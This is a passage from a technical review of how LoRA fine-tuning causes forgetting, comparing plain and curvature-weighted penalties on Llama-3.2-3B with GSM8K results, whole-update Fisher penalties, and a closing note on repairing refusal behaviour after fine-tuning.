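The explanation based on intruders doesn't establish that they move the sensitive directions. Intruders are singular vectors of a weight matrix, whereas the sensitive directions are eigenvectors of $F$, each a pattern of changes to the whole matrix. A new singular vector could leave these patterns much as they were. Estimating $F$ again from the LoRA-tuned models would show whether the sensitive directions had moved, and repeating the estimate after shrinking the intruders would show whether the intruders had moved them.

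In LoRA, the random starting matrix $A_0$ changes the direction of the first step, so a gradient orthogonal to the sensitive directions can still produce an update with a component along them. To apply the theory to LoRA, researchers would have to check its conditions along the path that $B$ and $A$ follow during training.

### A penalty weighted by curvature

A more direct way to learn whether direction matters beyond size is to restrict both during training. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, did this with LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, which they trained on GSM8K at rank 16. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the training loss:

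$$\text{penalty}=\sum_i D_i\,(w_i-w_{i,0})^2.$$

Here $w_i$ is one of LoRA's trainable parameters, $w_{i,0}$ is its starting value, and $D_i$ is its sensitivity, estimated by the squared gradient on data that represent the old abilities. The control was a penalty with every $D_i$ set to 1, which limits how far the parameters move regardless of direction.

The table shows selected results from their sweep over penalty strengths, averaged over three seeds. General ability is the average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. All figures are percentages.

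| Penalty | General ability | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Plain, weak | 62.4 | 26.2 |
| Curvature-weighted, weak | 62.7 | 26.2 |
| Plain, medium | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| Curvature-weighted, strong | 65.7 | 24.9 |
| Plain, strong | 65.7 | 19.1 |

At about the same math accuracy as ordinary LoRA, the plain penalty preserved 2.4 more points of general ability, and weighting by curvature added another 2.4. A strong plain penalty preserved as much as the curvature-weighted one but lowered math accuracy by almost 6 points. When the penalties were weak, the two kinds hardly differed. This suggests that the size and direction of an update both matter, and that direction matters more when the restriction is tight.

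These pairs come from the test results, so a developer could not have picked them in advance. When Sliwa and colleagues used separate validation data to choose settings that favored learning, general ability was 63.5% with curvature weighting and 63.3% with the plain penalty. Math accuracy varied by a point or two between seeds.

The curvature-weighted penalty also used data that the plain penalty did not, because Sliwa and colleagues estimated the sensitivities from the same three benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. However, sensitivities estimated from WinoGrande alone or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on all three benchmarks, so the benefit extended beyond the data used for the estimate. Flat-LoRA, which seeks flat regions without using data from old tasks, preserved about as much general ability as ordinary LoRA.

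In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so $A$ has no initial gradient and every $D_i$ for $A$ is zero. The curvature-weighted penalty therefore restrains only $B$, while the plain penalty restrains both matrices. Some of LaLoRA's advantage could come from leaving $A$ unpenalized. Applying the plain penalty to $B$ alone would test this.

Penalizing the whole update $\Delta W$ would avoid this asymmetry. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, compared penalties on ten image-classification tasks learned in sequence. Final average accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate Fisher penalties on the two LoRA matrices, and 87.9% with a Fisher penalty on the whole update. Retention was nearly equal under the two kinds of penalty, so most of the difference between them came from better learning of new tasks with the whole-update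 penalty.

Sliwa and colleagues used a base model and did not test refusals. Their penalty might protect refusals poorly in a model that almost always refuses, because the curvature for refusals would start out close to zero, and so would the penalty. Bach and colleagues avoid this problem by using the new task's curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method raises the loss on harmful content while keeping its steps small where they would most affect the new task. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA. The repair also trains on harmful examples, which Safe LoRA doesn't use, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from curvature.
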